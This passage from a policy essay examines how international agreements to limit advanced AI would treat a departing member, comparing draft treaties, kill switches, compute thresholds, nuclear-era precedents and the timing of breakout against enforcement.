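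A reserve would benefit from better methods only if its engineers learned them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it contained information that could speed up other developers. If the leaders keep their discoveries secret, even the gain of 0.3 points a year may be too high an estimate for an outside country. This supports Ward-Jackson and McBride's emphasis on a permanent programme, because chips in a warehouse would become outdated much faster than a team that trained models every month.

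### Could a reserve some months behind resist?

British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the results give some idea of what a lag means in a conflict. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the institutes asked models to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 recent flaws in browser software, the most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

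These results suggest that a member with such a reserve would lose a cyber conflict with the authority. The authority's AI would find vulnerabilities that the member's AI had missed, and the authority could run many more copies of it. The authority might disable the member's power grid or payment system before the member knew it was under attack.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In the coercion model, a member would only have to make the losses from holding it exceed the gains, and an opponent that succeeded one time in ten could still do serious damage. Defence also depends on more than the quality of the AI. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI-run attacks have so far used familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software, which a slightly older model could help a government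 fix. The same model could keep ministries running and the army supplied after the authority had switched off its own services.

The tests measured attacks on a weakly defended network, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how well a prepared country would hold out. A lag of some months probably matters most where one undiscovered flaw can decide the outcome. It matters less if the authority has to send soldiers to occupy towns. A member with trained troops and anti-tank weapons would also gain more from an older AI model than a member with only the model.

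An ageing reserve would also give a member a reason to leave the authority early, before it knew whether the authority would become abusive. A member that began six months behind and received no more chips would be 17 months behind after two years if it kept up with new methods, and 30 months behind if it only stored its old model. The declining state in Powell's theory has the same reason to act early.

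## What would proposed AI agreements do with a member that leaves?

A member that wanted to leave before its AI reserve became outdated would first need to know whether it could keep the reserve. No government has signed an agreement to limit the most advanced AI, but researchers have drafted several, which differ greatly in what a departing member would keep.

### Leaving without the chips

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such a "superintelligence" until people know how to make it safe, which might take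 decades.

The draft limits AI mainly by limiting the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what was used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research into better training methods.

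Article XV of the draft takes its grounds for withdrawal from earlier arms treaties. A member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to places the coalition's leaders approved, or permanently disable them. It would also have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. It would keep its army and any nuclear weapons, since the draft deals only with AI.

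Article XII would still apply to a state that had left. It lets members sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres if they have credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to build superintelligence. They may use force only as a last resort, and may not annex territory or change a government. MIRI's *Summary* lists orderly withdrawal among the procedures meant to make military conflict less likely. However, the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a former member that trained a model above those limits for its hospitals would count as a target.

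Scher and colleagues defend these barriers by arguing that a dangerous model trained anywhere would endanger everyone, and that one departure might start a race. They note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a member without chips needed three years to get new ones and train such a model, the others would have four years' warning, including the notice period. A member that refused to hand over its chips might need only a few months, but its refusal would be an open breach, and the others could respond with most of the notice period left.

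An even stricter agreement would scrap the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, so a breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI.

The terms are the same whatever a member's reason for leaving, including abuse by the coalition. Smaller members would have the most reason to worry about such abuse. The United States and China would form the Executive Council and could amend the agreement between themselves, while other members could only recommend changes. A small state that left because it objected to new rules might have to disarm under the supervision of the two governments that wrote them. The Council would review each attack under Article XII, but it decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's consent.

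Replying to a critic online, Scher wrote that he had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expected much negotiation over them. He did not think leaving would be attractive in any case, because members would have chips to run existing models, while outsiders would have none or would risk the coalition disrupting their work. This gives a contented member a reason to stay, but it also means the coalition could treat a member quite badly before that member would prefer to leave.

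The draft's defenders argue more broadly that a race would be worse for freedom. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, if anyone could. That is a serious argument for an agreement, but it doesn't help much in choosing between exit terms.

### The two members that nobody could disarm

The United States and China could probably leave on better terms than the text gives them. Both have nuclear weapons, and bombing data centres in either could start a major war. The Council could not order a surprise inspection in either country without that country's consent, so each would rely partly on its own spies to watch the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so neither government could wait long to respond if the other left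 with its chips.

They list three harsher options that might deal with this. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could have hardware locks that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left.

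Licences look the hardest of these to evade. A departing country might cut the cable that carries a shutdown signal, but it could not easily forge the licence renewals its chips needed. Putting data centres abroad would mean relying on the host country, which might keep the chips. All three options would give each great power leverage in other disputes. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either government could threaten to switch off computers that the other's banks and hospitals relied on. The draft leaves these options out, but without something like them Article XV would bind weak members much more tightly than strong ones.

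### Switches and split keys

A member without any AI of its own can also have protection if it can stop the common project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a detailed plan for the democratic AGI coalition that Forethought favours. The project would be called Intelsat for AGI, after the international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

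Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. Forethought includes both measures in case the United States takes over the data centres once they have produced AGI.

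This is a fairly pure form of disabling power. If American soldiers occupied the data centres, Japan could shut the machines down and any four founders could keep the weights locked, but none of them would have an AGI to use against the United States. Ukraine never got its blocking button, so the founders would be wise to insist on having their switches before construction began and to keep testing them.

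The protection has a technical gap because the project must unlock a model to use it, and whoever runs the data centre might copy the unlocked model unless special hardware prevents this. The other founders' switches would not work on a copy running elsewhere.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the project. If any one could stop it alone, and each had an independent 1 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 9 percent a year. Requiring three to act together would almost eliminate that risk, but a government that the project was mistreating would then need two others to help stop it.

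Votes would protect the smaller founders less than switches would. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. In the main proposal, major decisions such as deploying a model need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits the second condition. Up to 23 percent of the shares are for later buyers, and companies that buy them get no votes. If companies bought them all and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, just enough to make major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

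The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the general rule for such treaties from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state may also leave if all the parties consent. A dissatisfied founding member might instead wait for the renegotiation, due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but it might have little leverage by then.

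If the Netherlands left anyway, eight other governments could switch off its data centres, and its fragment of the encrypted weights would be useless alone. Those governments would presumably try to cancel its access to the kill switches when it had most reason to want them. It would still have ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and could stop exporting those machines. Forethought mentions this threat as a way to persuade the United States to join. The threat would work less well once the project had all the chips it needed.

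The Netherlands might also leave on friendly terms. Outsiders that agree not to train frontier models can be "in good standing", which gives them cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and the project's promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms are much gentler than MIRI's. But the remaining members would decide who was in good standing, and a former founder would have given up its best means of holding them to the promise. Its disabling power is therefore most useful while it is still a member and can use that power to make the others listen.

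### Letting members out to face an outsider

Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits training computation. Its members could not switch off one another's chips, and would obey mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice, and would not have to surrender its chips.

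Finke's four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. Finke cites about four months as the fastest anyone has yet built a frontier data centre, and wants members to be free to respond before the outsider can overtake them. MIRI's draft sets a longer notice period to give the remaining members time to remove the leaver's chips. Under Finke's terms, if a member needed three months after leaving to train a forbidden model, the others would have seven months' warning.

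If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. Treating the right to leave as insurance leads to almost the opposite conclusion, because a member has most to fear from an abusive authority when no capable state remains outside it. The conclusions differ because Finke worries about outsiders overtaking the agreement, and hardly at all about members needing protection from it.

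The evidence for leaving out the withdrawal clause is also thin. Finke points to controversial withdrawals from other treaties and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But any party could end that treaty after 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. The precedent therefore supports a fixed term better than a permanent commitment. Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. Secret violations may be more dangerous for the authority than an open withdrawal.

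### Sabotage without an authority

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't require states to join an agreement. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed about to give the rival lasting dominance. The sabotage would probably begin with cyberattacks, and the power might bomb data centres if the cyberattacks failed. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and suggest that states make it more stable by agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

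Every state would keep its chips and its independence, so the question of exit would not arise. But a state would be safe only as long as its rivals believed its AI was no threat to them. AI research is easier to hide than a reactor, and in Debs and Monteiro's theory, a rival may attack on suspicion alone when such work is hard to detect. Small countries that could not sabotage anyone would have to rely on the great powers to restrain each other. A state that left MIRI's coalition and kept its chips would immediately be in much the same position, except that its former partners would already know where its data centres were.

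### How much computation would a former member need?

Limiting computation works only if dangerous AI needs a lot of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

Under Intelsat for AGI, countries would need permission only above 10^27 operations, more than ten times what those models took. A former founder in good standing could therefore train a model of the same quality without permission if it had the chips and knew Anthropic's methods. The project could lower the limit as methods improved. Since June 2026, Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10^25 for national regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

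MIRI's limit of 10^24 is far stricter, but without the ban on research it would become less strict in effect over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could match the ability of a 10^26 run from 2026 after about four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found, it would take about two and a half years.

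A former member might not need large clusters to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so 80 of them could reach the limit in a year. Those 80 chips would make up only five of the largest clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored, and would have cost about $2.5 million in 2025. The coalition could also demand these chips before certifying a departure, but it would be looking for equipment that fits in one room. A run of 10^26 operations in a year would take 8,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

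The member would also keep its engineers, because inspectors can ship chips abroad but a free country could hardly hand over its scientists. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on counting computation. Another user replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. The reply is reasonable, since Kaplan's figure covers most of the models but not all.

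A limit could instead track what models can do. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base common limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would not loosen as training became cheaper, but it would miss what the model learned in later stages. Someone would also have to test the model, and a state that had left an agreement would have little reason to allow that.

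If training AI took less computing power, a departing member could more easily keep useful AI, but leaving might not be any easier. If the coalition could no longer disarm the member by taking away its large clusters, it would also have to monitor the member's engineers and small computers, or attack on weaker evidence.

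## Can the means to leave be separated from the means to cause catastrophe?

MIRI's draft would take a departing member's chips but let it keep its army. A more general rule would let members keep whatever makes them hard to occupy and forbid whatever can kill at a distance or in large numbers. That rule would have allowed Slovenia's anti-tank weapons but not a missile force. The McCloy–Zorin principles of 1961 were stricter and left states only forces for internal order. The looser rule works only if people can tell the permitted capabilities from the forbidden ones.

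### When can others recognise a defence?

Weapons that a state buys for its own safety often frighten its neighbours, who then buy more. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this "security dilemma" in 1978. He thought its severity depended mainly on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether a defensive force looked different from an attacking one.

One measure of whether attack or defence has the advantage is their relative cost. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar of attacking forces. If one state adds $100 million of arms, its neighbour needs to add only $50 million. The first state may respond with $25 million, and the race ends after about $200 million in total spending. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end.

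For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Fortresses and fixed guns come close. Russia's broad railway gauge did too, because it slowed an invader's supply trains and would have slowed Russia's own equally in an attack abroad. If defences look different from attacking forces, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get a warning when one of them starts to buy attacking forces.

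Many diplomats between the world wars thought nobody could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, although such missiles seem harmless to a neighbour. Jervis accepted that there was no sharp line, but he thought many weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive.

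His theory does not apply directly to a global authority, because it is about war between rivals. He counted missile submarines as defensive because they could destroy cities in retaliation but not the other side's submarines. Two hostile powers may well be safer if both rely on them. But an authority meant to prevent the death of millions could hardly let a member keep a submarine that can destroy cities.

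### An army that fights badly abroad

In the 1970s the West German researcher Horst Afheldt tried to design an army that could defend his country without threatening anyone. He feared that NATO's concentrated tanks and airfields invited a first strike, perhaps a nuclear one. He proposed spreading very small units across the whole country, so that no target was worth a nuclear weapon. Bjørn Møller, a Danish peace researcher, named this approach non-offensive defence and gave a condition for stability between two states, *A* and *B*:

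*D*ₐ > *O*ᵦ and *D*ᵦ > *O*ₐ,

where *D* is a state's strength when it defends its own territory and *O* is its strength when it attacks the other. If each army is worth 100 at home and 40 abroad, neither can conquer the other. The two need not be equal. A state half as strong, with 50 at home and 20 abroad, could still hold off the larger one.

Møller insisted that the character of a force depends on the whole and not on single weapons, and he belonged to a group that designed a force called the "spider and web". A version for a member the size of Slovenia might, to use invented numbers, have a web of 2,000 squads of 20 reservists. Each squad would cover 10 square kilometres that it knew well, with anti-tank missiles, mines and hidden stores. A few armoured brigades, the spiders, would move to wherever an attacker broke through. They would depend on the web for fuel, ammunition and warning,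 so they would soon run short if they crossed the border. The army would also lack the bridging equipment and long-range transport that an invasion needs.

Mikhail Gorbachev's government endorsed the idea in the late 1980s, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe cut the tanks, artillery and aircraft most useful for a surprise attack. The Soviet bloc collapsed at about the same time, so there was no chance to see whether such forces would have kept the peace between two hostile alliances.

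One difficulty is that a country as large as Russia needs to move troops thousands of kilometres just to defend itself, and those troops could also invade Estonia. Another is that an army unable to attack cannot rescue an ally or help an authority enforce its rules. Møller suggested that states each supply a different part of what an attack requires, such as aircraft carriers or logistics, so that only their joint force could attack. Each contributor would then have some disabling power over the authority's army, because it could withhold its part.

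### Four tests for a capability

An authority deciding what members may keep could judge each capability by four criteria. *Reach* is how far its harm would extend and how many people it would affect. *Conversion* is how quickly the owner could turn it to a forbidden use. *Visibility* is whether inspectors could tell the permitted use from the forbidden one. *Denial* is whether it protects its owner by stopping an occupier from controlling the country, rather than by threatening to hurt people elsewhere.

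| Capability | Reach | Conversion | Visibility | Denial or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light infantry, anti-tank weapons | A few kilometres | No quick route to mass harm | Good | Denial |
| Drones | From a few kilometres to well over 1,000 | Hours to weeks | Poor for range and payload | Both |
| Air defence | Up to a few hundred kilometres | Short for some missiles | Fairly good | Denial |
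| Cyber defence | Own networks, until someone turns the skills outward | Hours to days | Poor | Denial, with punishment close at hand |
| Enrichment plants | Continental, once there is a bomb and a missile | Days to months for the material, longer for a bomb | Good while inspectors have access | Punishment |
| Protective biological research | Possibly worldwide | Days to months | Poor | Denial of disease, not of occupation |
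| General AI systems | Possibly worldwide | Minutes to weeks | Very poor | Both |

Infantry with anti-tank weapons passes every test. It can still massacre a minority at home, but the tests don't cover this because they concern harm to outsiders. Air defence does nearly as well, although Russia has fired S-300 anti-aircraft missiles at ground targets in Ukraine.

Enrichment plants are large and easy to inspect, but they help a member resist the authority only if it uses them to build a bomb. Biological research is harder to inspect, and it can help protect a member without producing a weapon. Laboratories that develop vaccines may have to grow the germs they target. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore permits protective work, and it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme under cover of civilian research.

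Cyber defence has a similar problem, because engineers who search their own software for flaws find the same flaws an attacker would want. A member could show good faith by promptly reporting each one so that everybody could fix it. General AI poses a harder problem, because the same model might repair a hospital's network or attack a power grid, and an inspector could not tell which from the chips. A narrow system that only recognises incoming aircraft would do much better on all four tests.

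### What drones changed

In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers turned hobby quadcopters into bombers by adding a clip that released a grenade. By 2025 both armies were using small drones on an enormous scale, and vehicles could hardly move within ten kilometres of the front. This mostly helped the defender. Russia took a little over 4,000 square kilometres in 2024, about 0.7 percent of Ukraine, with very heavy losses. Mines and artillery also helped the defender, but a small country worried about occupation would want drones.

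The same war showed that the reach of drones is very hard to limit. In April 2024 Ukraine filled a light aircraft with explosives and flew it by remote control into an industrial site in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres away. On 1 June 2025 its security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia and over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Some of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The drones could fly only a short distance, but the lorries carried them close to their targets, so an inspector who measured their batteries would have learned little about what they could reach.

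Converting civilian equipment into weapons has become just as hard to control, since it takes only an afternoon to fit a farmer's drone with a grenade. An authority would do better to restrict explosives, germs and chemical agents than airframes. It might also limit software that lets drones choose their own targets. A single drone kills few people, and a hundred thousand piloted drones need thousands of willing pilots. If software removed the need for those pilots, a weapon now treated as local defence could cause mass harm.

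### The line of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was the first to try to draw such a line for atomic energy. It argued that the international authority should not own everything, because so complete a monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose public support. The report called an activity safe if, with little supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted. Medical tracers and small research reactors were safe, but the mines and plants that the authority was to own were not.

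Power stations were a borderline case, and the committee proposed denaturing their fuel by mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. This would make the fuel unusable in a bomb but not in a reactor. No ordinary chemical process can separate isotopes, so a country that seized the fuel would need a special plant. The committee estimated that it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a small number of weapons. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

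Twelve days after publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, publicly corrected the impression this had made. In a statement printed with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that denaturing alone could not give adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. How quickly a country could convert a reactor to making bombs therefore depended on whether it already had separation plants, perhaps in secret.

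Denaturing proved even less reliable for plutonium. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), some of the committee's advisers already knew in 1946 that better bomb designs might overcome the denaturing isotopes, and tests in the late 1940s proved those designs. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes the test as successful and gives a yield below 20 kilotons. But Jones (2013) points out that in 1962 "reactor-grade" covered any plutonium with more than 7 percent plutonium-240, and that the government has never revealed the exact percentage in the plutonium it tested. Power stations now typically produce plutonium with much more than 7 percent, so the test is weaker evidence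 about their plutonium than people often suppose.

New inventions also changed which materials counted as dangerous. By 1950 a State Department paper was warning that tritium would become a dangerous material if the hydrogen bomb worked, and that thorium might need controls as strict as uranium's.

The idea of denaturing survives in the rule that uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as low-enriched. *On the origins and significance of the limit* (2016) calls the origin of this threshold obscure, though governments rely on it constantly. Several designs for small reactors would use fuel just below it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reports a finding that such fuel could be used directly in a weapon. The American Nuclear Society (2024) objected to the analysis in an open letter. In January 2025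 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was planning to ask the National Academies to study the risks, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* (2025). The NNSA acknowledges that much of the earlier work is classified, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute.

Governments eventually gave up the 1946 division. As Nuclear Policy 101 notes, today's rules rely on inspection instead.

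The committee expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move and wanted the authority to keep re-examining it. That is sensible for safety but risky for a member that may want to leave, because the authority could reclassify the member's anti-tank missiles as dangerous in the year the member gave notice. The safe activities would not have made a member independent either, because safe reactors needed fuel made in dangerous reactors, which the authority would have owned. The committee estimated that every kilowatt from the safe reactors required about another kilowatt from the dangerous ones.

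### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has revived the search for technologies that protect people without threatening others. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued that free and decentralised government does best where defence is easy, and gave Switzerland's mountains as an example. He wanted engineers to give defenders a similar advantage through technology, and called the programme d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. It includes cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any country can make, secure software, and power and communications that keep working when supply chains fail.

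Most of these things do well on the four tests. A member with its own solar power and hardened networks would also be much harder to coerce by cutting off its electricity and payments. Buterin admits that some technologies fit on either side of the line, and vaccine research is an obvious candidate.

Buterin (2025) worries as much about central bodies as about their enemies. In *d/acc*, he observes that these bodies are often a source of risk, and mentions the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligence within about six years. They argue that defences will not be ready by then, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. Other critics add that a first mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to repair the damage.

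Buterin largely conceded the point about time. If legal liability for AI companies proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop unless it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so the bodies could not keep some running while stopping others. Inspectors would check chips at random.

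This last feature would help protect the right to leave. The hardware locks that Scher and colleagues considered would let outsiders cut off one country, so an authority could use them to punish a member that wanted to go. Under Buterin's scheme, the authority could stop that member's chips only by stopping everybody's, including its own. It could still misuse the switch, but the switch would be poorly suited to coercing a single member. The protection would not last long, however. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

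### A fortress with a laboratory inside

The hardest objection applies even if a member's army is purely defensive. Møller's condition for the member's safety is that its strength at home exceeds the authority's strength in attack. But the authority must also attack to close a forbidden laboratory by force. An army that can keep out a tyrannical authority can therefore also stop a legitimate one from closing the laboratory.

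Before the Second World War, for example, Germany built fortifications on its western border that could not be used to invade anyone but made it harder for France to punish Germany for what it did elsewhere. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that once they were built, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany, and would change their policies. Germany took Austria and then Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939.

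In the coercion model, this shelter matters most when the authority is unsure that the member has a laboratory. Suppose the member has a 0.3 chance of resisting successfully, the authority would lose 75 by attacking, and closing a laboratory is worth 1,000. If the authority is certain that the laboratory exists, its expected gain is 700, so it will attack despite the army. If it thinks the chance is only 10 percent, the expected gain falls to 70, which is less than the loss, and it will hold back. A good territorial defence thus protects a member against weak accusations, which is desirable if the member is innocent but disastrous if the laboratory exists. Even if the authority does attack, it may be too late, since fighting through 2,000 squads could take longer than finishing the weapon.

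### Inspection as the price of keeping arms

One reply is that members could keep their armies if they let inspectors go anywhere. Refusing an inspection would itself be a breach, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 proposals, and would raise the authority's suspicion well above 10 percent. Honest members would lose little, and the authority would seldom need to fight its way in.

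But inspectors who can enter any bunker also learn where the anti-tank missiles are, and members could reasonably fear that this information would reach their enemies. In January 1999 American officials said that their agents had used United Nations weapons inspections as cover for spying on Iraq, which the United States and Britain had bombed the month before. To reduce this risk, inspectors could carry instruments that detect only radioactive material or heavy electricity use, and members could veto individual inspectors from hostile states. Inspections limited in this way would work fairly well for enrichment plants and large data centres, but they would do little to find a small biological weapons laboratory, which can look like an ordinary laboratory.

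### Holding territory without protecting a site

The other reply is to permit defences that stop an army but not a precise attack on one building. A member could keep its infantry, mines and short-range drones but give up long-range air defence and deep tunnels. The authority could then destroy a laboratory from the air but could not govern the country. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 partly supports this, since the attackers wrecked the known enrichment plants without occupying any territory. It also shows a limit, because the attackers lost track of the uranium.

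A member without air defence could also be coerced by bombing. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, hitting power stations and bridges as well as soldiers, and Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces from Kosovo without a ground invasion. An abusive authority could bomb a member in the same way to stop it from leaving, however many anti-tank missiles the member had.

A compromise would let members defend their cities and power stations with short-range missiles but require them to put declared enrichment plants and large data centres well outside the protected areas. The authority could reach those sites quickly, and an attack on them would endanger fewer civilians. A government with a secret site would put it in the capital, where the missiles would protect it, so the arrangement would still need inspectors. It would also do nothing about a stolen copy of an AI model or a freezer of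 pathogens, because either could be moved by car.

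## Is there a stable middle ground?

Each member wants its own reserve to work against a tyrannical authority and other members' reserves to fail against a decent one. Whether the same reserve can do both depends largely on time.

### The timing problem

Suppose, for illustration, that a member with an enrichment plant could build a bomb in 90 days, and the authority could detect the attempt and close the plant in 60. The authority would keep its monopoly, but it could also close the plant in time if it had become a tyranny, so the plant gives the member no protection. If the authority needed 120 days, the member could build a bomb and use it to resist a tyrant, but also to threaten its neighbours. The monopoly requires the authority's response time to be shorter than the member's breakout time, and the member's protection requires it to be longer, so the plant cannot protect the member while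 the authority keeps its monopoly.

In practice neither side knows these times exactly, so each has to guess the chance, *p*, that the member would finish first. Suppose the response takes 75 days and the breakout is equally likely to take any time from 60 to 120 days. Then *p* is 25 percent. If better equipment shortens the breakout to between 45 and 105 days, *p* rises to 50 percent. A higher *p* protects the member better against a tyrant but makes it more dangerous to everyone else, so there is a trade-off between two aims that would be incompatible if the times were known.

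Some values of *p* might deter both sides. Say a contented member would gain 30 by finishing a bomb and lose 70 if the authority stopped it. It would try only if 30*p* > 70(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 0.7. A badly abused member has more to gain and less to lose, say 60 and 20, so it would try if *p* were above 0.25. Above that threshold, an authority that would gain 20 from abusing this member but lose 80 if the member then got a bomb would hold back. So if *p* is between 0.25 and 0.7, contented members would not try to build a bomb, and the authority would not abuse its members.

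But both sides would have to judge *p* fairly well, and a government that feels abused may be mistaken. If *p* is 0.4 and one such government tries, it has a 40 percent chance of getting the bomb. Ordinary rivals might tolerate that risk, but an authority meant to prevent even one use of the bomb hardly could.

A member can avoid this trade-off if its protection doesn't come from the dangerous capability. A trained territorial army is ready on the first day, though it may also protect a secret laboratory. The power to disable the authority's system, such as through the kill switches in Forethought's plan, protects a member without requiring it to have a system of its own. A third option is to make the authority depend on other members' consent, so that it responds quickly when they support it and slowly when they don't.

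### Enforcement that needs consent

A plant that allows a breakout could help a member resist abuse by the authority without helping it attack a neighbour. Suppose again that a breakout takes 90 days. The authority can respond in 30 days if all members help, but needs 200 if half refuse to provide troops, bases and fuel. If a member broke out to threaten a neighbour, the others would unite and stop it with 60 days to spare. If it broke out because the authority had imprisoned its elected government, half the others might refuse to help, and it would finish 110 days before the authority could act.

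This works only while the breakout time stays between 30 and 200 days. A member that needed 20 days would beat even a united authority, and one that needed 250 would lose even to a divided one. A reserve of AI chips would be particularly hard to keep within these limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, training that takes 90 days now would take about 15 days on the same chips a year later.

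The members' refusal must also physically limit what the authority can do, since an authority with its own army can carry on after losing a vote. The governors who withheld their militias in 1812 could obstruct President Madison because he had few other troops.

The authority's founders would have to decide how many members must take part in an operation. Suppose each operation needs help from a fixed number of the authority's ten other members, who decide independently. If each has an 80 percent chance of joining a justified operation and a 40 percent chance of joining an abusive one, requiring six members lets 97 percent of justified operations go ahead, but also 17 percent of abusive ones. Requiring eight cuts the abusive ones to about 1 percent, but also cuts the justified ones to 68 percent.

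Governments also refuse for reasons that have little to do with justice. George Perkovich and James Acton give examples in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a study of how states could enforce a ban. The world learned of Iran's secret enrichment programme in August 2002, but the Security Council took almost four and a half years to impose sanctions. Russia and China, among others, had asked for proof of Iran's intentions. When inspectors found that South Korea had carried out undeclared enrichment and reprocessing experiments, the United States lobbied to keep its ally from being found in breach. Enforcement might therefore be slower against a well-connected aggressor than against an abused member with few allies.

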